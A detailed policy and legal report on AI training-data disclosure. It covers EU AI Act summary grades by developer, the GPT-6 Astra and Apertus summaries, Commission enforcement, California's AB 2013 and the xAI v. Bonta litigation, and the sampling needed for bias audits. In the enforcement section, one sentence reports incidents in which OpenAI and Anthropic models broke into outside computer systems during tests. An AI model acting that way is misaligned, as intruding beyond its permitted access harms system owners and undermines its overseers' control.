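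Five months after the duty took effect, none of the leading AI companies had published a summary that followed the template. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers presumed that the companies were taking advantage of the fact that the Commission could not enforce the duty until August. The lab's counts fit that explanation, with 39 summaries found by 7 August, days after enforcement began, and 80 by early December.

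The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the current grades, which run from A+ to F. By December the lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries and listed another 46 models that it believed should have had a summary. The table shows some of the developers.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models without a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
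| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ | 0 |
| NVIDIA | 2 | C+ to B | C+ | 0 |
| Amazon | 1 | C+ | C+ | 1 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| ByteDance | 4 | C | D to D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
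| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |

The count of missing summaries is uncertain. The lab calls its list preliminary and may have overlooked some summaries, since developers often put them in obscure places. The law also lets one summary cover several models if its content would be identical for each. A developer that builds a new version on an existing model only has to describe the additional data and link to the original summary. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The omission may be lawful if Sol is a modest modification of Luna, but outsiders can't tell whether it is.

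*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, August 2026) describes recurring faults in the summaries. Most developers named Common Crawl without identifying the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, so site owners couldn't recognise or block them. Google wrote one summary for a family of models it had trained in different ways. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain filters for illegal content, but not whether it had used them. xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material.

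### GPT-6 Astra and Apertus compared

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's European release, illustrates a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. OpenAI follows the layout closely and fills in almost every field. It ticks the highest band for text, images, audio and video. It describes the language coverage as "multilingual, with strong English coverage" but doesn't list the languages.

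OpenAI names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and lists it only for text. This could be correct if Common Crawl is far larger than its other public text datasets. But OpenAI also reports using public image, audio and video datasets, and names no large ones. That would comply with the 3 percent rule only if OpenAI had used at least 34 public datasets of each type, with none above the threshold.

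The template has "yes" and "no" boxes for reporting licensing deals. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", ticked it, and explained that it has "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. It describes its other private data as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* repeats that sentence with only the model's name changed.

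For web data, OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, which is useful to site owners, and gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so either someone else collected the earliest pages or the dates refer to something other than OpenAI's own crawling. The template calls for a list of domains, but OpenAI gives categories such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals".

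The answers on user data are easy to misread. OpenAI ticks "no" for conversations with the model and "yes" for data from its other products, giving ChatGPT and Codex as examples. It presumably takes "the model" to mean GPT-6 Astra itself, which had no public users before its release. Anyone who read only the first answer would conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on conversations.

OpenAI discloses more about synthetic data. It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources and says it also used specialised internal and outside models. An auditor who found a fault in one of the three named models would know to look for it in GPT-6 Astra.

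The summary for Apertus has very different content. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, the Swiss AI Initiative completed every field, stated when one didn't apply, and earned full marks for its public datasets, though the summary included some irrelevant information. The evaluators treated most of the follow-up questions on private, crawled, user and synthetic data as inapplicable, which suggests that the Swiss team used none of these.

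The comparison therefore favors Apertus, because a developer that trains only on public datasets has few secrets to protect and little to explain. Bielik, an open Polish model fine-tuned from a Mistral model, is a fairer comparison for web data because its developers used crawled pages. For OpenAI, the table below uses scores from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), which assesses an earlier model that received the same overall grades as GPT-6 Astra. Each cell gives the transparency and usefulness scores in percent.

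| Section of the summary | Apertus | Bielik | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 75 / 94 | 87 / 94 | 67 / 91 |
| Public datasets | 100 / 100 | 87 / 100 | 50 / 8 |
| Private datasets | 100 / – | 100 / – | 35 / 100 |
| Crawled data | 100 / – | 84 / 51 | 73 / 24 |
| User data | 100 / – | 100 / – | 74 / 50 |
| Synthetic and other data | 100 / – | 100 / 100 | 93 / 71 |
| Processing | 100 / 100 | 99 / 71 | 90 / 57 |

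Bielik's summary is clearly better on crawled data than OpenAI's, but it still loses nearly half the points for usefulness. GPT-5.5's private-data section gets 100 percent for usefulness only because the method bases this score solely on how easy the section is to understand, and a sentence about a "diverse set of domains" is easy to understand. The grades are best checked against the answers themselves before anyone relies on them.

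Trade secrecy may not explain every gap. A rival would learn very little from the version of Common Crawl a company used, since every version is public and most laboratories use several. OpenAI could have a better argument for withholding its domains, but the Commission already weighed trade secrets when it set the 10 percent rule. Fear of lawsuits is a more likely motive for many omissions, because thousands of publishers could use a list of domains to start building a case.

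### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty. It can order corrections and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027, and their developers may leave gaps in the summary if they explain why they can't recover the missing information.

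The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, recalls that the office had been very cooperative until then. The office has also opened a complaints channel, which rightsholders could presumably use to report a missing or empty summary.

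The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the recipients included developers that hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request. OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act* states that the company publishes its summaries in accordance with Article 53(1)(d).

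A developer that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine for not answering. The requests are only a preliminary step toward a possible formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). By early December the Commission had apparently announced no finding or fine over a public summary. It may be focused instead on incidents during the summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems during tests. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated those incidents as the first real test of the law. That month Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, also noted criticism that enforcement was slow and had limited resources.

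The AI Office would most obviously start with the domain list, because it can see the omission without examining any data. The field itself requires a list of domain names, and the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) repeated that requirement in July 2026. This counts against a developer who argues that categories of site are enough because the explanatory notice describes a "summary list" in "summarised narrative form". To discover that a developer had left out an embarrassing dataset, the office would need either the data or the confidential documentation that developers must keep for the office.

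Neither Article 53 nor the template appears to have changed. European legislators agreed on amendments to the AI Act in 2026 but kept the timetable for Article 53, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. The Commission has said only that it may revise the template based on experience. Blankvoort and colleagues want the Commission to explain what a good answer to each question contains and to collect all the summaries on one website.

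The EU may make larger changes. In March 2026 the European Parliament called the existing rules on AI and copyright insufficient, and the Commission replied that it would explore other ways for rightsholders to get the information they need. The Commission has also asked the public whether that information is adequate, and may propose a law in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026).

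A modest option would be to make the voluntary domain lookup compulsory. The botanist could then get an answer about her own site without the developer publishing the other 900,000 names. A rival could try to reconstruct the full list by asking about every domain, but the developer could prevent this by answering only people who prove they control the site, for instance by placing a small file on it.

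## California's disclosure law and the constitutional protection of trade secrets

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which the governor signed in September 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 3111 of the Civil Code. Unlike the European Commission, which tells developers which fields to fill in, California gives them a list of topics and leaves the format and most decisions about detail to them. xAI went to court largely because the law has no template and no procedure for claiming that an answer is a trade secret.

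### Twelve topics and a "high-level summary"

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use in California or substantially modifies one, for instance by fine-tuning it. Before releasing the system, the developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The law covers free systems, reaches back to releases from January 2022, and doesn't exempt small companies or open-weight models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

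The summary must address 12 topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces. Some need little more than a yes or no, such as whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted material. The table compares several others with the European template.

| Topic | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
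| Sources | The sources or owners of the datasets | Large public datasets and the top 10 percent of crawled domains |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Whether it has licences and for what kinds of content, but not from whom |
| Size | Number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers | One of three very broad bands |
| Purpose | How the datasets further the system's purpose | Not required |
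| Cleaning | Whether and why the developer cleaned or changed the data | Handling of copyright opt-outs and illegal content |
| Dates | Collection period and date of first use | Latest collection date and crawling period |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market |

On paper, California requires more than the Commission does on several points. The "owners" of a dataset could include a publisher that licensed its archive, and an honest account of how each dataset furthers the system's purpose might reveal how valuable the developer thinks that dataset is. But much depends on how "high-level" is interpreted. The text doesn't clearly forbid a developer from describing its sources as "licensed publishers" and their purpose as "improving the model".

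The law exempts systems that serve only security and integrity or the operation of aircraft, as well as defence and national-security systems available only to federal bodies. It makes no exception for trade secrets. But a year later California passed SB 53, its law on the most powerful models, which lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish.

AB 2013 also names no enforcer and sets no penalty. According to Popular AI, a legislative committee expected the state to rely on its Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. That law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but AB 2013 doesn't specify whether a missing summary counts as one violation or one per user.

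### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI published

OpenAI's California disclosure covers its systems as a group. It sorts the data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives around 2018 as the start of collection, while OpenAI's European summary for GPT-6 Astra dates the web collection from March 2013. The two dates may refer to different things, but a reader can't tell from either document.

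xAI posted its disclosure on 30 December 2025, inside a document called the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. It names public internet data, third-party material and data from users, again in broad groups. Anthropic has posted a disclosure too, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide from an advocacy group that supports the law. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with its models, had already named similar groups: public web pages, third-party data, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who allowed it, and synthetic data.

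The three companies publicly describe their training data in almost interchangeable categories. An illustrator who wonders whether Grok was trained on her drawings might get a type of source and a collection period to investigate, but no list of works. An auditor would learn that user data went into the models, but not how much or at which stage. The European summaries are more useful, even when developers fill them in badly, because the template at least requires them to name Common Crawl and their own crawlers.

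A rival would also learn almost nothing from this much detail. If it satisfies the law, xAI has lost no secret and has little basis to sue, so its case depends on the possibility that California will demand more.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, the day before it posted its own disclosure. Its complaint called the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It made three claims: that California was taking its property without paying for it, that the law forced it to speak, and that the law was too vague to follow.

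In January xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop California from enforcing the law against it during the suit. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) explains the harm of disclosure with an example from legal data. Every developer might use the federal courts' websites, but one that also thought of Justia, a free legal site, or assembled its own collection of lawyers' briefs could train a better model. Competitors that learned of these sources would collect them too. The motion also says xAI protects this information by having staff sign confidentiality agreements and giving each employee access only to the datasets a project needs, for a limited time.

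Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He found that xAI had the right to sue, because California wouldn't promise not to enforce the law against it, but he ruled against xAI on all three claims, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

On property, the judge accepted that a dataset could hypothetically be a trade secret, but found that xAI hadn't identified one. The complaint conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". It didn't allege that xAI's datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above his, requires companies to describe their secrets specifically enough to distinguish them from what the industry already knows.

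xAI came closer on speech. The judge thought it had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but an injunction requires a likelihood. He also left room for evidence that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California could achieve its aim with less.

xAI also argued that the law was too vague because it left words undefined. It said that "dataset" might mean a single collection or the whole public internet, and that it couldn't tell whether a summary had to be 100 words or 100 pages. It also objected that the law's list of 12 topics isn't complete. The judge observed that xAI had used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He held that an incomplete list gives developers more guidance than no list, and that even a law with no list can be lawful. He left open whether the law covers only the data used for training or all the data used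 in "development", since the statute uses both terms.

xAI appealed within two weeks, and the judge later paused the case in his own court. In its opening brief in May, the company called his decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California replied in July that facts which help consumers choose between models are "classic commercial speech", a phrase quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It also argued that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI still hadn't named a secret it would have to publish. xAI answered in September that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals.

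Three judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court hadn't published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and developers must keep publishing summaries in the meantime. The constitutional claims will probably still need a trial or a further ruling, whatever the appeals court decides about the injunction.

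The less detail California says it wants, the easier its law is to defend in court, but the less useful the law is to anyone outside the company. xAI's position is also awkward, because it has to argue both that the law is too vague to understand and that it clearly requires companies to disclose trade secrets.

### The takings argument, premise by premise

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. To win a claim under it, xAI must show that its dataset information is a trade secret, that a trade secret is property, that the company reasonably expected to keep the information secret, that publication destroys its value, and that California pays no compensation. Courts have considered most of these points in earlier cases about syrup, pesticides and cigarettes.

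| Case | What the law did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Corn Products v. Eddy* (Supreme Court, 1919) | Kansas made a syrup company print the percentage of each ingredient on the label | The law stood |
| *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (Supreme Court, 1984) | Congress let EPA disclose pesticide companies' test data and use them to assess rivals' products | A possible taking, but only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978 |
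| *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (federal appeals court in Boston, 2002) | Massachusetts made cigarette companies report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and could publish the lists | The law fell |

xAI could still repair the first premise, on which Judge Bernal ruled against it. Courts accept filings under seal, so a company can describe a secret to a judge without describing it to its rivals. The privately assembled collection of briefs in xAI's example would be a good candidate, and even the decision to use Justia might qualify. "Court decisions and legal websites", however, gives away neither. xAI also points out that judges in copyright suits have ordered the parties to keep training data confidential. This is weak support, since such an order shows only that a judge wanted the material handled carefully, not that every detail in it was a trade secret.

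*Monsanto* settled the second premise by holding that the Constitution protects a trade secret as property if state law does. xAI also relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California must compensate farm owners if it gives union organisers a right to enter their land. The right to exclude others is even more central to a trade secret than to a farm, so xAI argues that forced publication is automatically a taking. If the court agreed, California's reasons for the law would hardly matter. But in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court also described the right to exclude as central, and it still weighed the company's expectations before deciding. The main opinion in *Reilly* balanced the interests too.

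Under the balancing test, which comes from a 1978 case about Grand Central Terminal, courts weigh the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic harm and the character of the government's action. Monsanto's expectations depended on when it had submitted its data. Before 1972, no law specifically guaranteed that the data would stay confidential. From 1972 to 1978, companies could mark their trade secrets, and the law forbade EPA to reveal them. After that, Congress openly notified companies that EPA could disclose health and safety data. Monsanto had a reasonable expectation of secrecy strong enough to make disclosure a taking only for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978.

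xAI began developing models in the spring of 2023, nine or ten months before a legislator introduced AB 2013. It released Grok-1 that November, but Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out after the governor had signed the law. A developer that collected data in 2025 could hardly be surprised by a disclosure duty, whereas xAI has a better complaint about the data behind Grok-1. Even there, xAI relies on general trade-secret law, which stops rivals from stealing secrets. California never promised, as Congress did in 1972, that the government wouldn't reveal them.

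However, *Monsanto* helps xAI in one respect, because the company received a licence to sell pesticides in exchange for its data, and nobody needs a licence to offer a chatbot. The main opinion in *Reilly* held that permission to keep selling a legal product in Massachusetts wasn't a comparable benefit. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, when it ruled that the government can't treat the ordinary sale of produce as a benefit and ask for property in return.

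LawAI, a legal research institute, stresses the opposite principle, that states may set conditions for companies that want to sell in their markets, and that disclosing a trade secret can sometimes be one of them. The best authority for this is *Eddy*, which concerned a blend of corn syrup, molasses and sorghum sold in Kansas. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer has no constitutional right to sell goods without giving buyers "fair information of what it is that is being sold". It also allowed the state to require ingredient percentages, which today's American food labels leave out. The case is more than a century old and predates the modern takings test, but the Court cited it with approval in *Monsanto*.

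The fourth premise is true of anything a developer publishes, but the value lost depends on how detailed the disclosure is. *Reilly* is a difficult precedent for California here. The Massachusetts lists would have ranked the ingredients without giving quantities, as food labels do, and the main opinion still found a "potentially tremendous" economic impact, because rivals could have reverse-engineered the recipes more easily. But Massachusetts didn't let cigarette companies group dozens of substances under a term like "natural flavor", as food companies can. AB 2013, as California reads it, lets developers describe everything in collective terms. If the state began to demand the name of every licensed archive, AB 2013 would look much more like the Massachusetts law that was struck down.

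xAI is right that AB 2013 provides no compensation, but a statute doesn't always have to, because California's constitution lets owners sue for the value of property that the state has taken. Similarly, the Supreme Court refused to block the pesticide law in *Monsanto* because the company could claim compensation from the federal government afterwards. A court might therefore tell xAI to publish first and then sue California for compensation. xAI cites a 2023 ruling in which another appeals court let drug companies seek an order against Minnesota's insulin programme because they would otherwise have had to sue for compensation repeatedly. That exception fits xAI less well because publication destroys a secret only once, although each new model might bring a new loss.

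xAI makes a further argument that the law has no public purpose because its main beneficiaries are competitors. The Supreme Court rejected something close to this in *Monsanto*. Rival pesticide companies benefited directly from being able to rely on Monsanto's data, and the Court accepted more competition as a public purpose. The main opinion in *Reilly* was stricter about the benefit to the public. A state that wants to destroy valuable secrets, it held, should show "more than a possible beneficial effect". California would find this hard if it demanded exact details, because few consumers could use them.

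If the law requires developers to disclose only broad categories of data, as California reads it, the takings claim probably fails, because those categories are neither secret nor very valuable. Developers would have a stronger claim against a rule that made them publish their exact data mixtures, particularly for data they had collected before anyone proposed the law.

### Why a regulator can see more than the public

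The Court explained in *Monsanto* that the owner of a trade secret loses the property right in it by disclosing it to people who have no duty to protect it. Regulators normally have that duty, so a confidential filing would avoid most of this dispute.

The cigarette companies in *Reilly* were already subject to such an arrangement. Since the 1980s, federal law had required them to give the federal health department a list of their additives that didn't have to identify the companies or brands. The Massachusetts law required a list for each brand and allowed the state to publish it.

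More recently, in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected an industry challenge to an Oregon law that requires drug companies to explain their prices to a state agency. The agency withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release. In its motion, xAI contrasts AB 2013 with laws like Oregon's, under which officials decide case by case whether the public needs the information.

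California could fix the weakest point in its law by adopting a procedure like EPA's, in which developers would give the withheld details to a state agency that rules on each trade-secret claim. A developer that used this procedure would have trouble arguing that California had destroyed its secrets, and the state would know what it was keeping from the public. California would also need an agency with enough staff to read the filings, which AB 2013 doesn't provide.

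Who receives a disclosure also matters under the First Amendment. Following *Stolfi*, Judge Bernal distinguished between reports to the government and statements that a company must make directly to the public. According to PPC Land, he treated AB 2013 as requiring public statements, which generally face the strictest review unless they count as commercial speech.

### Which test fits a factual summary

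Freedom of speech includes the freedom not to state facts as well as opinions. Courts apply one of several tests to a law that compels speech. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is closely fitted to a compelling interest, and the state usually loses. Commercial speech gets less protection. The usual test for it, from *Central Hudson* (1980), requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary.

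*Zauderer* (1985) sets an even easier test for some required disclosures. Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to add that a losing client might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state can require such purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

xAI asks for strict scrutiny and relies heavily on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against another California law. That law made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. A company can't answer such questions without taking a position on a political controversy, whereas it can state when it collected its data without taking a position on anything. xAI also argues that the exemptions for aircraft, security and defence systems favour some viewpoints over others.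 LawAI finds this weak, since an exemption based on what a system is for doesn't obviously favour any opinion.

xAI's better argument is that California wants to expose training data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and so influence what models say. Judge Bernal traced the phrase to a union federation that had supported the bill, and found nothing like it in the statute. He wrote that a consumer might simply want to know whether a model had trained on medical research before asking it about an illness, and that xAI's claim that no consumer could use such information "strains credulity". xAI is surely right, though, that most people will judge a chatbot by its answers.

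He therefore treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied *Central Hudson*. He was inclined to think they also met the conditions of *Zauderer*, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used that test outside cases about misleading advertising. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, wants the appeals court to apply *Zauderer* and compares the summary to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also favours a relaxed standard for accurate facts about commercial products, which carries some weight because the institute exists to defend free speech.

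Nine days before the argument in xAI's case, a different Ninth Circuit panel ruled on California's climate disclosure laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. It divided the information those laws require into three kinds, and AB 2013 can be compared with each.

The first was a company's own greenhouse gas emissions, including those from the energy it buys. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court treated these figures as commercial speech and applied the intermediate test, without deciding whether *Zauderer* might apply. The court compared the figures to "product warnings in capital markets" and noted that no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. Most of what AB 2013 requires resembles these emissions disclosures, because the sources, dates and amounts of a developer's data are facts about its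 own product.

The second kind was emissions by suppliers and customers. The court held that reporting these emissions was not commercial speech, because they were too remote from the company's own operations, and that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. xAI could argue that a purchased dataset is similar, because the developer may know little about its origins. The comparison is imperfect because the developer trains its model on the vendor's data, whereas a supplier's emissions are not part of the company's product. A duty to report what the vendor pays its annotators would be closer to the emissions rule that the court rejected.

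The third kind was climate risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws and lawsuits and judge how climate change should affect their plans. The court saw these as value-laden opinions on a contested subject and again applied strict scrutiny. AB 2013 avoids this problem because it doesn't require developers to say how biased their data is. A legislature that wanted to know would run less constitutional risk if it required facts, such as the languages and countries in the data, and left the judgment about bias to auditors.

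*Zauderer* seems the better fit for a factual summary. The Ninth Circuit has applied it outside misleading advertising, including in a 2019 case about radiation notices in mobile phone shops, so Judge Bernal's reason for avoiding it isn't very strong. The account of how each dataset furthers the system's purpose is the topic that fits worst, because the developer has to give an explanation as well as a fact, but a one-sentence explanation of why a dataset was used is hardly a political statement.

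California could well win under either test, although it would need more evidence under *Central Hudson*. In the climate case, the court credited studies showing that companies required to report their own emissions cut them by about 7 to 8 percent. But it rejected another justification, preventing misleading claims, because the record didn't support it. Nobody has comparable figures for training-data summaries. The vague summaries published so far may even help xAI, which can argue that consumers have learned nothing from them.

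xAI can also use the exposure of trade secrets to support its speech argument. Under *Central Hudson*, it can argue that the law is more extensive than necessary because a confidential filing would be enough. California can answer that a confidential filing doesn't inform consumers. That answer supports requiring a broad summary, but it gets weaker as the law requires more details that only a competitor would understand.

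### What the ruling could affect

If the court decides only that California can't make xAI reveal its secrets, or that AB 2013 is too vague, other AI laws will probably survive. Applying strict scrutiny to all factual disclosures would threaten those laws far more. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which require transparency from AI developers. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies more grounds to sue and delay a law. Supporters of AB 2013 told Transformer they thought xAI was unlikely to win.

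The Supreme Court could also change the rules. In March, xAI (2026) filed a brief there supporting the drug industry, arguing that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning also endangers companies in other industries. The climate ruling is only preliminary, and the full Ninth Circuit could rehear it.

The TRAIN Act, a federal bill introduced in the Senate in July 2025, raises fewer constitutional problems. It would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used her work subpoena the relevant records, which she would have to keep confidential. A developer would find it harder to call this a taking, because the information would go to one person with a duty to protect it instead of to every competitor. The bill would help novelists and illustrators more than AB 2013 does, but it would give auditors and consumers nothing. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027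 unless it passes before then.

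## What an audit for bias needs to see

A bias audit checks whether an AI system treats some groups worse than others, and tries to find out why. Suppose a health service is considering a chatbot and wants to know whether it will understand patients who write in African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar. The health service could ask whether the developer collected text from diverse sources, whether the training data contain the dialect in about the proportion that the population uses it, or whether the finished chatbot gives these patients worse answers than it gives others.

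A developer can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Text from ten thousand websites may contain almost no African American English. A model trained on very little African American English may still handle it adequately if the developer corrects for this during fine-tuning.

### Which level of disclosure serves which goal

Shen and colleagues listed the usual goals of data disclosure and the lowest of their five levels that would serve each goal. The table condenses their list.

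| Goal | Lowest level that serves it |
|---|---|
| Learn whether the data contain personal information | Dataset and supply-chain information |
| Find out whether one's own name or likeness is in the data | Membership query |
| Confirm that the developer collected data from diverse sources | Dataset and supply-chain information |
| Confirm that the developer took steps to improve data quality | Dataset and supply-chain information |
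| Judge whether to trust the model's predictions about someone like oneself | Dataset and supply-chain information |
| Confirm that the data are representative | Sample access or full access |
| Check whether a copyrighted work is in the data | Membership query |
| Check compliance with licences and terms of use | Supply-chain information |
| Confirm that the developer kept test questions out of the training data | Dataset information |
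| Check whether a particular test question is in the data | Membership query |
| Learn how the developer's data workers were paid and treated | Supply-chain information |

Auditors can judge the diversity of sources from documentation only if it includes amounts. OpenAI's European summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions "region-specific portals", but a reader can't tell which regions they cover or how much text they supplied. Shen and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check such claims with membership queries. The queries could confirm that the developer used some Nigerian newspapers, but they couldn't show whether those newspapers made up 1 percent of the text or a millionth of it.

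Shen and colleagues are right that an auditor needs at least a sample to check representativeness, but the sample has to be random. Their category of sample access also includes the public portion of a dataset and the prompts behind synthetic data, and an auditor can't learn much about the whole dataset from either. A developer could avoid handing over any documents by calculating the dialect's share itself, but the auditor would then have to trust the developer's arithmetic and its definition of the dialect.

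The table has no row for equal treatment because no amount of data disclosure can settle whether a model treats people equally. The closest row covers whether people can trust a model's predictions for someone like them, and documentation seems too low a level of disclosure for that. A patient who learns that the developer used medical journals and health forums still doesn't know how often the chatbot misunderstands people who write as she does. Test results for her group would be much more useful.

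### How large a sample an auditor needs

Suppose a dialect makes up about 2 percent of the documents, and an auditor wants to estimate its share to within 0.2 percentage points. The standard formula for the number of randomly drawn documents is:

> n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²
>
> n = 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.002² ≈ 18,800

Here p is the expected share, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence. The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, so 18,800 documents are enough for a collection of ten million or ten billion. Halving the margin of error quadruples the required sample, to about 75,000 documents.

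Measuring rarer dialects requires far more documents. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues classified only 0.07 percent of the documents in C4, a public dataset of web pages, as African American English. A sample of 18,800 documents would contain about 13 such documents. To estimate that share to within a tenth of its value, an auditor would need about 550,000 documents, which is still less than 0.2 percent of C4.

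The auditor may also want to know what the dialect documents contain. If their share is 2 percent, the original sample would include 376 of them. If a quarter of those repeated stereotypes, the margin of error on that estimate would be more than four percentage points in either direction.

The formula assumes that the auditor draws each document independently. Copying a few large files is easier, but documents in the same file tend to resemble each other. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues examined 105 million documents drawn in whole blocks from one very large dataset. Their margin of error was roughly fifteen times what the formula gives for that many independent draws.

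Labelling errors can matter more than sampling errors. If a classifier recognises 90 percent of the dialect documents but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, a true share of 2 percent will look like 2.8 percent. That 0.8-point error is four times the auditor's target margin, and a larger sample won't reduce it.

A random sample large enough for the auditor would also let a competitor estimate the data mixture, which is one of the developer's better candidates for a trade secret. Anyone who holds the 18,800 documents can sort them by source instead of by dialect. If computer code makes up 20 percent of the dataset, they can estimate that share to within about 0.6 percentage points. The developer could hide the mixture by drawing the same number of documents from each source, but then nobody could work out the dialect's overall share without knowing the real proportions. It makes more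 sense to give the random sample to an auditor with a duty of confidentiality, who can publish the dialect's share and keep the documents private.

### What auditors have found in open datasets

Auditors have done their most detailed work on datasets that anyone can download. One of them is C4, a cleaned version of the pages that Common Crawl collected in April 2019. Developers have trained several language models on it. C4's makers discarded every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, which was originally compiled to filter a search engine's suggestions.

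Dodge and colleagues compared the 395 million documents from before this filter was applied with the 365 million that remained. The filter had removed 42 percent of the documents classified as African American English and 32 percent of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those classified as White-aligned English. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only about 31 percent belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientations were especially likely to be removed, even when they discussed topics such as same-sex marriage.

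Full access to the finished dataset would not have revealed any of this, because the evidence was in the documents that had been removed. Shen and colleagues' levels don't clearly cover discarded data. When the raw material is public, as Common Crawl is, a developer can solve the problem by disclosing the filter so that outsiders can run it. For a private crawl, the auditor would need samples from before and after filtering.

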